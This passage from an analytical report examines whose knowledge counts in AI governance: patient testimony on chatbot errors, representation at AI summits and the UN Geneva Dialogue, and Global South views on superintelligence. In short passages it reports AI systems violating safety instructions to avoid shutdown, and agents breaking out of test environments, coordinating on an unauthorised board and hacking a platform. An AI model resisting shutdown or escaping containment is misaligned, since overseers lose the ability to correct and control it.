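Wynne wrote before Fricker and did not call this epistemic injustice. Under the test from earlier in this report, the farmers had relevant knowledge and the scientists discounted it, but the cause is less certain. Wynne emphasises that the scientists habitually treated farms and soils as if they were all alike and sounded more certain than they were. That could be arrogance about local knowledge in general, without a prejudice that followed hill farmers into other parts of their lives. Any injustice would then be incidental at most, in Fricker's terms.

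Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists of science, argued in 2002 that the farmers were experts without certificates, having spent their working lives with hill sheep. On this view, the case is a reason to listen to people with long practice in the matter at hand, but not to give special authority to a Cumbrian shopkeeper. The same reasoning would apply to AI. Halima's word on wrong doses deserves weight because she is a nurse who speaks Hausa and has watched patients use the chatbot. Being Nigerian would not give a banker the same knowledge.

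### What experience can establish

People who use an AI system, or have it used on them, are often the first to know its effects. If a company claims that its chatbot never gives a wrong dose in Hausa, one accurate record of a wrong dose in Halima's notebook disproves the claim. If the company claims that fewer than one answer in a hundred is wrong, her forty entries can't show whether that is true until someone also counts the right answers. Forty errors in 80 answers would be a disaster, but forty in 40,000 would be one in a thousand, which might be better than the advice her patients could get elsewhere.

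To estimate the error rate, an institute could take a random sample of 300 questions from patients, asked in Hausa, and have nurses check the answers. If the nurses found no errors, the institute could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. (With no errors in *n* independent trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.) Nurses could recognise wrong answers and also make sure that the questions were ones patients really ask.

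Experience is also good evidence about institutions. A mother whose welfare payments stopped may not know how the software works, but she knows that she rang the helpline eleven times and nobody answered. Villagers in a landslide area likewise know whether the last warning reached them, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that a system that predicts landslides is of little use if the state cannot get its warnings to villages.

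Knowledge of how institutions behave often stays useful longer than knowledge about a model. A company may replace its chatbot within months, making Halima's entries out of date, but the ministry that ignored complaints about the old system will probably ignore complaints about the new one. Even a researcher who cares only about far more capable AI has a reason to ask people how their institutions behave, since the same institutions may have to control that AI.

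Lived experience is much weaker evidence about capabilities that no system has yet shown. Years of working with today's chatbots will not show a nurse whether a later system could deceive its developers. Experiments are better evidence. The UN panel reports laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, which nobody would have learned by asking users. AI safety researchers therefore have the best excuse for leaving out testimony when they study future capabilities.

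Testimony can mislead even about present effects. The people who come forward may be the worst affected, the angriest or the best connected, and a charity may choose witnesses whose stories suit its campaign. Testimony is therefore a poor basis for estimating how common an effect is, but it still has other uses. Benchmarks are also unrepresentative when researchers write most of them in English, and the usual response is to write better ones. An institute can likewise gather more representative testimony by interviewing a random sample of a clinic's patients, including those who were happy with the chatbot.

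Witnesses also get causes wrong. A patient who became ill after following a chatbot's advice might have become ill anyway. An investigator can therefore separate what a witness observed from how the witness explains it. The investigator can check the log to see whether the chatbot told the patient to take six tablets, but needs a doctor to judge whether the tablets damaged the patient's kidneys. Investigators should also separate experts' observations from their explanations, since the government's scientists were wrong about the soil of Cumbria.

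Nobody has experienced an unprecedented event, so this objection to lived experience applies equally to experts. A forecaster in Oxford has no more experience of superintelligence than a farmer in Malawi. The forecaster may have an advantage from years of studying the arguments, but not from experience. Some unprecedented events also have familiar parts. An AI takeover of a government could involve officials giving up a decision to a machine and then refusing to take it back, which many people have already seen.

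AI safety researchers already act on incomplete evidence when the stakes are high. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that wait for proof of a danger may find that it is too late to prevent it. Anyone who accepts this about extinction cannot consistently dismiss Halima's notebook just because it falls short of a controlled study. They can reply that extinction justifies action on weaker evidence because it is far worse than a wrong dose. That is a good reason to spend more on preventing extinction, but it has no bearing on whether Halima is telling the truth.

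## Who is heard in AI policy forums

Suppose Halima's clinic has now counted the chatbot's right answers as well as its wrong ones, and she proposes that governments adopt a common form for reporting medical errors by chatbots. Governments discuss such ideas at summits and United Nations (UN) conferences. Her proposal has to get through four stages there, and a different injustice could stop it at each one. First, someone has to invite her or put the subject on the agenda. Second, she has to get a turn to speak. Third, the people running the session have to take up her point. Fourth, the drafters have to include it in the final text.

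| Stage | Injustice that could occur | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation and agenda | Hermeneutical marginalisation | Organisers settle what the subject covers without the people it affects |
| Speaking | Participatory injustice or testimonial smothering | Speakers cannot attend for reasons unrelated to their knowledge, or say they held back because nobody would take it in |
| Uptake | Testimonial injustice | Hearers give the same claim, with the same support, more weight when it comes from someone else |
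| Final text | Contributory injustice | Drafters understand a concept, have no good reason to reject it and still use their own |

Distributive injustice can affect every stage, because each one takes money and trained staff. A dropped proposal proves little by itself, since most of the proposals made at any large conference are dropped.

### Invitations from Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It focused the summit on the risks of the most capable models and kept the guest list short. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the closing declaration, and the only African signatories were Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. In an open letter, more than a hundred organisations and campaigners complained that the summit had marginalised the people AI affects most. The short guest list may have helped to get both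 the United States and China to sign. But the declaration mentions developing countries as needing help to build AI capacity, without recognising that people there know something about AI's risks.

In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI counted the members of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them. Another 118 countries, or 61% of the UN's members, had joined none, and these were mainly in the Global South. Some of the initiatives came from clubs such as the G7, which Malawi could not have joined regardless of the quality of its ideas. The count is therefore good evidence of who was invited, but not of whether anyone disbelieved Malawi.

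The figure is also out of date as a description of who takes part in AI policy forums. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to all member states. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. If all the delegations were from UN members, at least 88 of the group of 118 must have attended, because only 75 members are outside that group.

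People invited to a policy forum have less influence when its subject is already fixed. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, has an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Fattahi (2026), in an analysis also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes the report as the most comprehensive international assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI so far. The nominees advise, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers decide what goes in. A nominee from Nairobi could improve the chapter on cyberattacks but could hardly add one on welfare software. A report does need limits, and other bodies can cover welfare. Finding out whether the writers discount some nominees would require seeing the nominees' comments and the writers' replies. The UN's climate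 panel publishes comments and replies for its own reports.

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi was the first in the series held in the Global South. Fattahi points out that India called it a summit on AI's "impact", not its "safety", and built the programme around people, planet and progress. As host, India therefore had the say over the agenda that Southern governments had lacked at Bletchley. Digital Watch reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the meeting that a few wealthy countries or billionaires could not decide AI's future alone (*Keynote-António Guterres*, 2026).

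Moving a summit to Delhi changes which government sets the agenda, but not necessarily who else has a say in it. A university centre in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, a coalition on rights and technology, set up a project to strengthen civil society's part in the summit, according to MAP-AI's *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue* (2026). Five months later, two Southern coalitions were still dissatisfied. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* summarises their view that the many summits on AI had "failed to tackle" corporate power and the extraction of labour, minerals and data from the South.

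### Forty scientists, counted two ways

The UN's scientific panel on AI, which reported the translation errors in Tigrinya, has forty members. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (Danish 2026, *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*). The United Nations lists each member with a country. Sorting those countries into the UN's regional groups gives the following breakdown, shown with approximate population shares.

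| Regional group | Members | Share of panel | Share of UN member states | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% | 18% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% | 58% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 12% | 4% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% | 8% |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 37.5% | 15% | 12% |

The "others" include the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. This group's share of seats is two and a half times its share of states and about three times its share of population. Latin America is the most underrepresented region by number of states, but by population it and Africa have slightly more than their share of seats, while Asia-Pacific has less than half of its share. Neither measure is obviously right for a scientific body, which also needs people who know the subject. Africa's fifth of the seats is high compared with the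 publication counts given earlier.

Counting members by where they work changes the result. At least six of those from the Global South had posts at universities in Europe or North America around the time of their appointment:

- Mennatallah El-Assady (Egypt) in Zurich
- Tegawendé Bissyandé (Burkina Faso) in Luxembourg
- Rita Orji (Nigeria) in Halifax, Canada
- Adji Bousso Dieng (Senegal) at Princeton
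- Alvitta Ottley (Saint Kitts and Nevis) in St Louis
- Hoda Heidari (Iran) in Pittsburgh

Half of the African members are on this list. The United States has two members by nationality but at least seven by workplace, including a Latvian and an Italian.

Counting panel members by nationality gives a rough idea of the languages and institutions they grew up with, but not of who pays them now, whose computers they use or which colleagues they need to impress. Counting them by workplace shows those things but misses what they brought from elsewhere. A Ghanaian professor in Toronto, for example, may know far more about clinics in Kumasi than anyone else in her department, and may visit them every year. Neither count shows social class. A professor in Kampala has probably never applied for the kind of loan that a scoring system denies to market traders. The counts also don't show whose objections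 changed the panel's report.

Panel members serve in a personal capacity, but governments do not always treat them that way. In June 2026 the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) said it was "very proud" to have an "Emirati colleague" on the panel.

### Getting to Geneva

The organisers of the Geneva Dialogue worked to widen participation. Two small countries, El Salvador and Estonia, chaired it. The chairs asked for volunteers to lead the four themes and received 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations, according to the United Nations' *Co-Chairs' letter* (2026). The selection criteria included geographic balance and diversity of perspective. Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions for the Dialogue came from Asia and Africa, and that civil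 society sent more than any other group.

Some of this openness came after pressure. In April 2025, campaigners objected in ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* that the draft founding resolution gave civil society no structured role. The openness also had limits, because according to the United Nations, volunteers from outside government had to apply "at the level of senior representative or equivalent". That requirement would probably have ruled out a nurse, for example.

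Three months before the Dialogue, 32 organisations sent the chairs a list of practical requests, published as Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked for help with visas, travel costs and internet access, consultations that suited different time zones, and documents at least seven working days in advance. They also asked for information in as many languages as possible. The UN's six official languages do not include Hausa, Hindi, Swahili or Portuguese. A health worker who speaks only Hausa therefore needs someone else to present her evidence in Geneva, and may never learn how they worded it.

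One practical barrier is getting a visa in time. Geetha Raju, of the Center for Responsible AI at an Indian Institute of Technology, was due to speak in the session on safety, but a colleague read out the statement instead. The colleague explained that "She could not get a visa at such short notice", according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a machine-made transcript. The colleague was presumably a member of the scientific panel, having stressed that the statement was not on the panel's behalf. An institution with someone that prominent in the room could still be heard, but a village clinic would have lost its turn.

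Raju's case fits participatory injustice better than testimonial injustice, because nothing suggests that a visa official doubted what she knew about AI. The same short notice would have been much less of a problem for a Japanese or Brazilian speaker, who wouldn't need a visa for a short visit to Switzerland, as citizens of India, Pakistan and nearly all African countries do.

A large ministry can send someone to every AI forum, but a diplomatic mission with four people in Geneva may have to follow trade, health, refugees and human rights as well as AI. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports a complaint from Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organisation in Nairobi, that discussions of AI governance are disproportionately concentrated in Geneva. Danish adds that the discussions are spread over many forums with overlapping agendas, which has sometimes pushed developing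 countries' priorities aside.

According to the transcript of the safety session, the chairs called on sixteen governments to speak from the floor. Four of the nine from the Global South (Botswana, Togo, Oman and Iran) did not answer, and neither did two of the seven others (Austria and Bulgaria). The numbers are too small to show a pattern, and the transcript does not record why these governments did not answer. A delegate may have been in another meeting, or may have decided not to wait for a three-minute slot.

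Those who did speak had little time, and the organisers switched off microphones to enforce the limit. Equal time limits favour familiar ideas, even though they treat every speaker the same. A delegate who supports "interoperability" can assume that the audience knows the arguments, while someone who thinks the word "safety" leaves out half the problem has to explain why first. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions found that governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly, and that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented.

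### Three interventions and what became of them

Orembo's article on African harms, discussed earlier, also describes this session. The organisers framed it around interoperability, which means making different countries' rules compatible. Orembo argues that, as a result, participants discussed how to connect national frameworks instead of what safety is. She picks out three interventions that raised the neglected question.

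Pakistan's delegate was the most direct, saying that a small number of states and firms set the standards for trustworthy AI. The delegate warned that if developing countries are absent from this process, the standards will be "exported rather than shared". The delegate also asked for help building the capacity to test AI systems, saying that a country must be able to assess these systems before it can trust them.

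According to Orembo, South Africa's delegate demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries, but this demand is hard to find in the transcript. There, the delegate praises existing frameworks, says that AI is entering defence and other sensitive sectors, and then adds, "Otherwise, governance risks reinforcing existing inequalities." Nothing before "otherwise" explains it, so the transcription software seems to have dropped a passage, possibly the one Orembo heard. The transcript is not an official record, but anyone who relied on it would miss the delegate's demand.

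Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, argued that "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence." In 2025, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Countries with the most computing power therefore have more influence over which risks researchers measure and in which languages. The minister spoke as an insider, however, since she co-chaired the session and Costa Rica belongs to the OECD.

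Some of this reached the closing remarks. The other co-chair, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, said that most of the world, not just a handful of powerful countries, should help develop the frameworks behind interoperability, and also mentioned visas. Bogantes Zamora called for evaluations that reflect different languages and cultures, and for shared reporting of AI incidents. Shared reporting was the main proposal in Raju's statement, but the UAE's adviser had also called for it, so it is impossible to say whose words influenced Bogantes Zamora.

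The chairs of the whole Dialogue later issued the final text as a summary. It had to cover more than 3,000 participants and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the chairs saw emerging agreement: the promise of AI if countries build capacity as well as access, the divides in infrastructure and skills, human rights, especially the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation.

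The South's requests for capacity are therefore prominent. Pakistan's question about who defines safety is not among the four areas, though "inclusive" approaches are. The drafters may have understood the question and replaced it with a more comfortable one about participation, which would be contributory injustice. Or they may have left it out because a list of agreements omits disputed points by design, whoever raised them. We would need the drafters' reasons to know which explanation is right. The 32 organisations had asked for such reasons, in published reports explaining how the organisers dealt with each contribution.

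### Whether hearers discount research from poorer countries

In these cases, no two speakers made the same claim with the same support, so none of the cases tests credibility directly. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *Explicit Bias Toward High-Income-Country Research* (2017), Matthew Harris and colleagues asked 347 English clinicians to rate research abstracts twice. Between ratings, the researchers switched an abstract's stated source from a rich country to a poor one, or the reverse, without telling the clinicians. They could then compare each clinician's two ratings. Because the text stayed the same, a consistent difference had to come from the stated source.

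The clinicians rated an abstract as more relevant, and were more willing to recommend it to a colleague, when it appeared to come from a rich country. Their overall ratings of the strength of the evidence did not differ significantly. Fricker's testimonial injustice is about being believed, and the clinicians seem to have believed both versions about equally, so the result is not a simple example of it. They may have reasoned that a study from a poor country would apply less well to patients in England, which is sometimes true. Assuming this about a treatment that works the same way everywhere would be a prejudice.

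An earlier experiment by Harris and other colleagues, reported in 2015, found even less bias. They gave four abstracts to 899 academics at American schools of public health. The source affected how willing the academics were to recommend the work for only one of the four abstracts, and it did not significantly affect how they rated the evidence in any of them. Bias of this kind therefore seems to exist only in some groups and for some research.

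The experiments only partly apply to AI policy. Clinicians read abstracts alone and have no reason to please the author's government, whereas diplomats listen to a speaker in person and have national interests to defend. Raters who know little about a subject might also rely more on who is making a claim, and many delegates know little about AI. This is a reason to expect a larger effect in policy forums, but nobody has measured it.

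The result on relevance may be the most useful. If people in London receive a careful study of chatbot errors from Kano, in northern Nigeria, they may accept every number and still treat it as a study of Nigeria rather than of chatbots. The researcher would then be believed but have no influence on how anyone tests the model. A fair experiment would give officials the same study with its source changed, and ask separately whether it is true, whether it matters outside Nigeria and whether they would act on it.

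### Heard on inequality but not on technical risk

Being believed too readily can also be a problem. Fricker thought that excess credibility did not usually wrong the speaker, but Emmalon Davis (2016) argues in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons* that it can when it comes from a stereotype. The hearer typecasts the speaker by treating her as an authority on subjects stereotypically associated with her group. The hearer may also treat her as a spokesperson, taking her answers to represent everyone in the group. This ignores what she has learned as an individual, even though it can look like respect, and it can leave her little chance to speak about anything else.

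In AI policy, typecasting would mean that organisers ask a Kenyan computer scientist about inequality and a Canadian one about loss of control, although both study loss of control. Counting speakers by nationality would make the conference look inclusive, because the Kenyan scientist is on the programme. Comparing the topics speakers are asked to address with the topics they study would reveal the problem.

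Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) quotes three of the people who briefed a Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All three work in North America. Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, and Altman for fast systems to report and classify them. These proposals were close to the one in Raju's statement in July, though the idea was already widespread. The Council had good reason to question Altman and Amodei, since their companies build the systems being discussed. The contrast with Raju suggests who gets invited to explain technical risk at the highest level, but it doesn't show that the Council would have rejected the same advice from India.

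Southern speakers in Geneva discussed technical risks as well as inequality. Costa Rica's minister talked about verifying the identity of AI agents and revoking their permissions. Bangladesh's delegate listed adversarial attacks and data poisoning, in which someone plants false material in the data a model learns from. Orembo's summary, that most Southern governments argued over power and capacity, omits these technical concerns. Even a sympathetic reporter can reduce speakers to a type, if only because an article has to be short.

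Data poisoning allows a rough comparison because an Asian speaker and Latvia's delegate both raised it, the latter in more detail. Neither co-chair mentioned it at the end, so in this one case the European speaker's point got no more recognition than the Asian speaker's.

People from the South may also choose to talk about inequality because they think it is the most important subject. The two Southern coalitions themselves chose to ask the Dialogue to end "AI extractivism", make companies accountable and pay for public computing power. But funders and organisers may reward Southern groups for working on inequality, and a group that wants to study deceptive models may find no funding. If it works on inequality instead, the expertise it gains would be real, and inviting it to speak on the subject would be reasonable.

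### Disbelief or lack of power

A diplomat from a poor country might find this focus on credibility naive. The diplomat could argue that powerful states know Pakistan is telling the truth about who writes safety standards, and ignore it because Pakistan cannot compel them to listen. This would still be unjust, but it would not wrong Pakistan as a knower.

If the problem is that speakers are disbelieved, better evidence or a more trusted messenger should help. If the problem is that they lack power, powerful states will accept the evidence and do nothing. Aneja and Gupta's account of Geneva supports the second explanation. They write that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms thoroughly, and that the main challenge now is to act. The Dialogue had no authority to make anyone act, and the United States was absent or stayed on the margins, so speakers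 there could not persuade it.

The safety session suggests the same. Nobody in the transcript disputes Pakistan's claim, and the British minister, Seema Malhotra, said that the Global South should be central to the discussion. But diplomats rarely say openly that they don't believe a colleague, so we would expect polite agreement with no result under either explanation.

Power also affects what people can find out. If Costa Rica is right, a country with few computers produces little evidence about AI, so hearers may reasonably doubt what its delegates say about how a model behaves. Halima's poor records raised the same problem, in which an earlier distributive injustice gives hearers a reason for doubt. The diplomat's explanation and the epistemic one would both be true, at different times.

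Small rich countries might help to separate the effects of credibility and power. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and little military or economic power, but Costa Rica's minister held up Estonia's work on AI agents as an example. If officials listen to Estonia because of its record in digital government, credibility matters apart from power. But Estonia also belongs to the European Union and NATO, so it may get some of the attention because of its allies. A cleaner test would be to track similar proposals from countries with equal power but different reputations, but most conferences don't keep good enough records for this.

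The diplomat's explanation works best for states and for the final text, which governments bargain over. It works less well for a researcher without a visa or a nurse whose report a reviewer never passes on, because neither is asking a powerful country to give anything up.

### Whom the delegates speak for

A government with little influence in Geneva can still be powerful at home. Aneja and Gupta point out that hierarchies exist within nations as well as between them. They also report that the Dialogue largely left out AI in war and domestic surveillance. Southern governments may have welcomed this omission as much as Northern ones did. A ministry that runs welfare software with no right of appeal has a good reason to talk about its lack of computing power rather than about that software.

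Philosophers and activists call one version of this problem elite capture, in which a group's best-placed members take over its representation or resources. A delegate can win a greater voice for the Global South and use it to protect the ministry. This would increase the number of Southern speakers without helping the families who lost their payments.

The 32 organisations that wrote to the chairs asked for protection against reprisals for people who take part. A mother who describes a faulty welfare system to the UN may have more to fear from her own government than from diplomats in Geneva. If she keeps quiet for that reason, her silence is closer to that of Cremer and Kemp's private supporters than to testimonial smothering.

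Including civil society groups does not automatically solve the problem of who is heard. Some did have a prominent place. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network with members in many countries, spoke in the high-level segment for governments and warned that countries were rushing into AI governance before they had got digital governance right (Chima, 2026, *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*). But nobody elects civil society groups, and their staff tend to be educated city dwellers who speak good English and know how the UN works.

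Their evidence can still be valuable, and so can a government's. A health ministry may have records from 600 clinics, and a campaign group may have interviewed 50 families whom the ministry would prefer to ignore. Each can report accurately on people it does not represent. To judge what they say, the audience needs to know how they got their information and what they might have reason to leave out, and their nationality reveals little about either.

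## Global South arguments about preparing for superintelligence

Some researchers want to prepare now for decisions about superintelligence. If a ministry adopts a bad rule for today's chatbots, people can complain and get it changed, but decisions about superintelligence may come too fast for that and be much harder to reverse. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could soon produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Even if AI systems pursued the goals their developers intended, other dangers would remain, such as a small group using the systems to seize power.

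Their forecast starts from growth in research effort, which is about 4% a year for human researchers worldwide. On the trends they cite, running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on. Together, these trends multiply AI research effort by 25 each year. If AI and humans contribute equal amounts of research effort at some point, then a year later the human part will have grown from 1 to 1.04 and the AI part from 1 to 25. The total will have grown from 2 to about 26, a 13-fold increase.

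MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up more in mathematics and computer science than in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development. A new cyberattack tool could therefore be used against a Nigerian hospital well before the hospital receives a new malaria drug.

Institutions would struggle to keep up with faster technological change. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met eleven months after the General Assembly created it. At ten times the usual speed, roughly nine years' worth of technological change would have happened in those eleven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century at that speed, with thirty newly independent countries writing constitutions within a year. Some of the real constitutions were already rushed. Kenya's leaders negotiated theirs in London before independence in 1963, and the country did not adopt a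 thoroughly new one until 2010. Kenyans who lived under the first have relevant experience of how hard it is to undo founding decisions made in a hurry.

### Decisions that would bind outsiders

Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals, such as AI tools that help officials make decisions, would mainly affect the people who adopt them. Others would bind people who had no part in making them. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries so that no one gains too much power. Someone has to decide which countries count as democratic. People living under a dictatorship would have chosen neither their government nor the rule that kept data centres out of their country. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse also want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to the best AI.

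They also want early work on property claims in space, because space could become valuable once machines can mine and build there. A first-come rule would favour the few countries and companies with rockets. In 1976 several countries on the equator, including Colombia, Kenya and Indonesia, claimed the part of the geostationary orbit above them, where a satellite stays over one point on the ground. Richer countries rejected the claim, but a later international plan reserved at least one orbital position for every country in some frequency bands. Countries that reach space late can therefore get a share if someone argues for them before the positions are taken.

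A third subject is the rights of digital beings, meaning AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. If the United States gave such systems a right not to be deleted, an American company might apply the rule to all its customers, including a clinic in Kano that wanted to replace a faulty assistant. Agreements on sharing power after superintelligence arrives would bind even more people. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these agreements are feasible only before it arrives, presumably because a country that already has superintelligence has little reason to share power.

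If there will be no time to consult people later, that is a reason to consult them now, even though urgency can seem to be a reason to leave such matters to a few experts.

### What countries without frontier models can influence

Some Southern researchers accept that highly capable AI could cause a global catastrophe and want their governments to help prevent it. Abungu, Malonza and Adan, then of the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, observe in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023) that most research on preventing such a catastrophe is about the United States, China and Europe. They note that Open Philanthropy, when hiring for AI governance that year, preferred specialists in US, EU, British or Chinese policy.

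They describe four ways in which a country without its own leading model could still matter:

1. Developers might train highly capable AI on its supercomputers or in its data centres. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, four of them among the world's 500 fastest.
2. Its data workers might rate a model's answers during training.
3. Its programmers might take a powerful model that someone has released openly and train it further, perhaps making it dangerous.
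4. Its diplomats might help to write or block international rules.

The first three give a government something to regulate, but only while developers need what the country offers. If Kenya set strict conditions for rating work, a company could move the work to another country or give it to an AI system. Kenya would lose the jobs, and the model would be no safer. A coalition of countries would have more power, and Abungu and colleagues include coalitions in their argument.

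Abungu and colleagues rely on precedents for the fourth point. Southern governments influenced climate negotiations by arguing that a move away from fossil fuels would hold back growth, and patent rules by arguing that public health matters more than intellectual property. In 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed that patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health. But in that case poor countries were mostly asking for more freedom for themselves. Persuading the United States and China to limit their own most valuable technology is harder. Abungu and colleagues also ask what would happen if Southern governments came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial to their development. Those governments might then use the same influence to oppose safety rules.

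This argument for including the South is mostly about leverage. The 2023 paper opens with a warning from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country". A summit could invite India for its supercomputers and still ignore what Indian researchers know about AI, which would give India some power without correcting any credibility deficit.

### Why the South might have more to lose

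*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a later paper by Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), defines such AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people. It warns Southern governments of six dangers: a harsher economy, more destructive wars, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation, the further subordination of Southern cultures, and AI that acts against human values, possibly to the point of human extinction.

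The economic danger, which Singh and Vale raised about call centres, is that companies will automate offshored work and bring it home. Robots could later replace factory workers too, and cheap labour has long been the South's main advantage in trade. But according to GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide*, a World Bank study found that generative AI threatens to automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, against more than 14% in advanced economies. This weakens the argument as it applies to today's AI, though the paper is about more capable systems, and a small share of a country's jobs can earn a large share of its foreign income.

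Extinction would not affect the South more than other regions, but the other dangers might, because they depend on existing weaknesses. For example, Africa had more than fifty conflicts between non-state armed groups in 2017, according to the paper. Where courts and regulators are weak, people could also gradually lose control of AI.

The two papers define the Global South differently. The first includes Singapore and names it and India as countries that could be influential. The second excludes Singapore and describes countries with weak institutions, recurring wars and little capital. The countries with the most influence are therefore often not the ones with the most to lose. India may have both the supercomputers and the vulnerable service jobs, but Malawi would have to hope that India's diplomats considered Malawi's interests.

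### Superintelligence as a story that serves its builders

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork in Ireland, rejects the idea that governments should organise themselves around superintelligence. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the idea of superintelligence from American nuclear strategists of the 1950s, who treated intelligence as pure calculation, through Yudkowsky and Bostrom to the technology companies. He argues that the idea now helps those companies, because if a machine might soon save or destroy humanity, its builders look indispensable, ordinary regulation seems trivial, and investors accept enormous valuations. Microsoft, for example, put $13 billion into OpenAI.

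O'Sullivan also argues that this story hides other ways of building AI. Indigenous organisations such as Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand treat data as a collective resource whose use needs collective consent, and some Southern projects run small, locally governed systems for health care or farming. He says these projects treat intelligence as tied to relationships and places, rather than as a general ability in which a machine could surpass any person.

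O'Sullivan does not use the term epistemic injustice, but what he describes resembles hermeneutical marginalisation, because a small group formed the concept of superintelligence and the rest of the world has to plan around it. That does not make the concept wrong, since the concept of sexual harassment also began with a small group and women in many countries have found it useful. The builders' financial interest is a good reason to check their claims against outside evidence, but the claims could still be true, just as a drug can work even though its maker profits from it.

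The danger also does not depend on one theory of intelligence. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July 2026, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents were not superintelligent, but the incident shows that developers can lose control of AI. If such agents broke into a hospital's records, the hospital would have the same problem whether or not its staff considered intelligence relational.

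O'Sullivan's account of the companies' motives has also become harder to apply. He wrote that the fear of careless competitors rules out any genuine pause. In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier", meaning slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details. A company that mainly wanted to go faster would have little reason to ask for this. O'Sullivan could answer that companies already in the lead might benefit from a slowdown, depending on its rules.

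### Southern people as witnesses only to present harms

O'Sullivan's essay describes people from the Global South as low-paid moderators of violent content or builders of modest local systems. It includes no Southern researcher's view on superintelligence, though Abungu and colleagues had published one. This omission does not show that O'Sullivan would disbelieve such researchers, but it could lead readers to think that superintelligence is a Northern interest and that Southern people know only about the harm they suffer.

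A hearer who assumes this typecasts them, and may commit a testimonial injustice while trying to correct one. Suppose the safety institute invites Halima to present her notebook of wrong doses, and everyone believes her. She then says that junior nurses at her clinic have stopped questioning the chatbot, and asks who will be able to overrule a later system that orders drugs by itself. The chair thanks her for her experience and puts her question to a forecaster from Oxford, who makes the same point, and the group discusses it for an hour. If the chair passed over Halima because the chair assumed that nurses from Nigeria have nothing to say about the future, she has suffered a credibility deficit.

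The chair could reasonably trust the forecaster more than Halima on what later systems will be able to do. But Halima was describing how staff behave around a machine they have come to rely on, and she has better evidence about that than the forecaster does. An African researcher who has spent years studying highly capable AI has an even stronger claim to be heard, because dismissing that researcher would mean ignoring expertise as well as experience.

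Abungu and colleagues could tell O'Sullivan that if Southern researchers refuse to discuss superintelligence, its builders will make the decisions without them. O'Sullivan could reply that Southern researchers who adopt the builders' concept lend it credibility, and may do so partly because donors pay for it. The 2023 paper gives him some support, because it assumes that the risk of catastrophe is plausible and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. But it would be insulting to suppose that Kenyan researchers believe in the risk only because of funding, without asking the same about researchers in California. It would be equally wrong to assume that a Southern critic of superintelligence doesn't understand the concept.

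O'Sullivan and Abungu and colleagues agree on more in practice than their starting points suggest. O'Sullivan supports proof of safety before a system is released, public control over computing power and international limits on the most dangerous research. Abungu and colleagues fear authoritarian rule and manipulation, which existing surveillance systems already make easier. Research in Nairobi on how a court could suspend a government's AI system would be useful under either view. They differ more over whether a small research group should spend its next grant on testing advanced models or on studying the labour conditions of data workers.

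### Pacing and gatekeeping at the General Assembly

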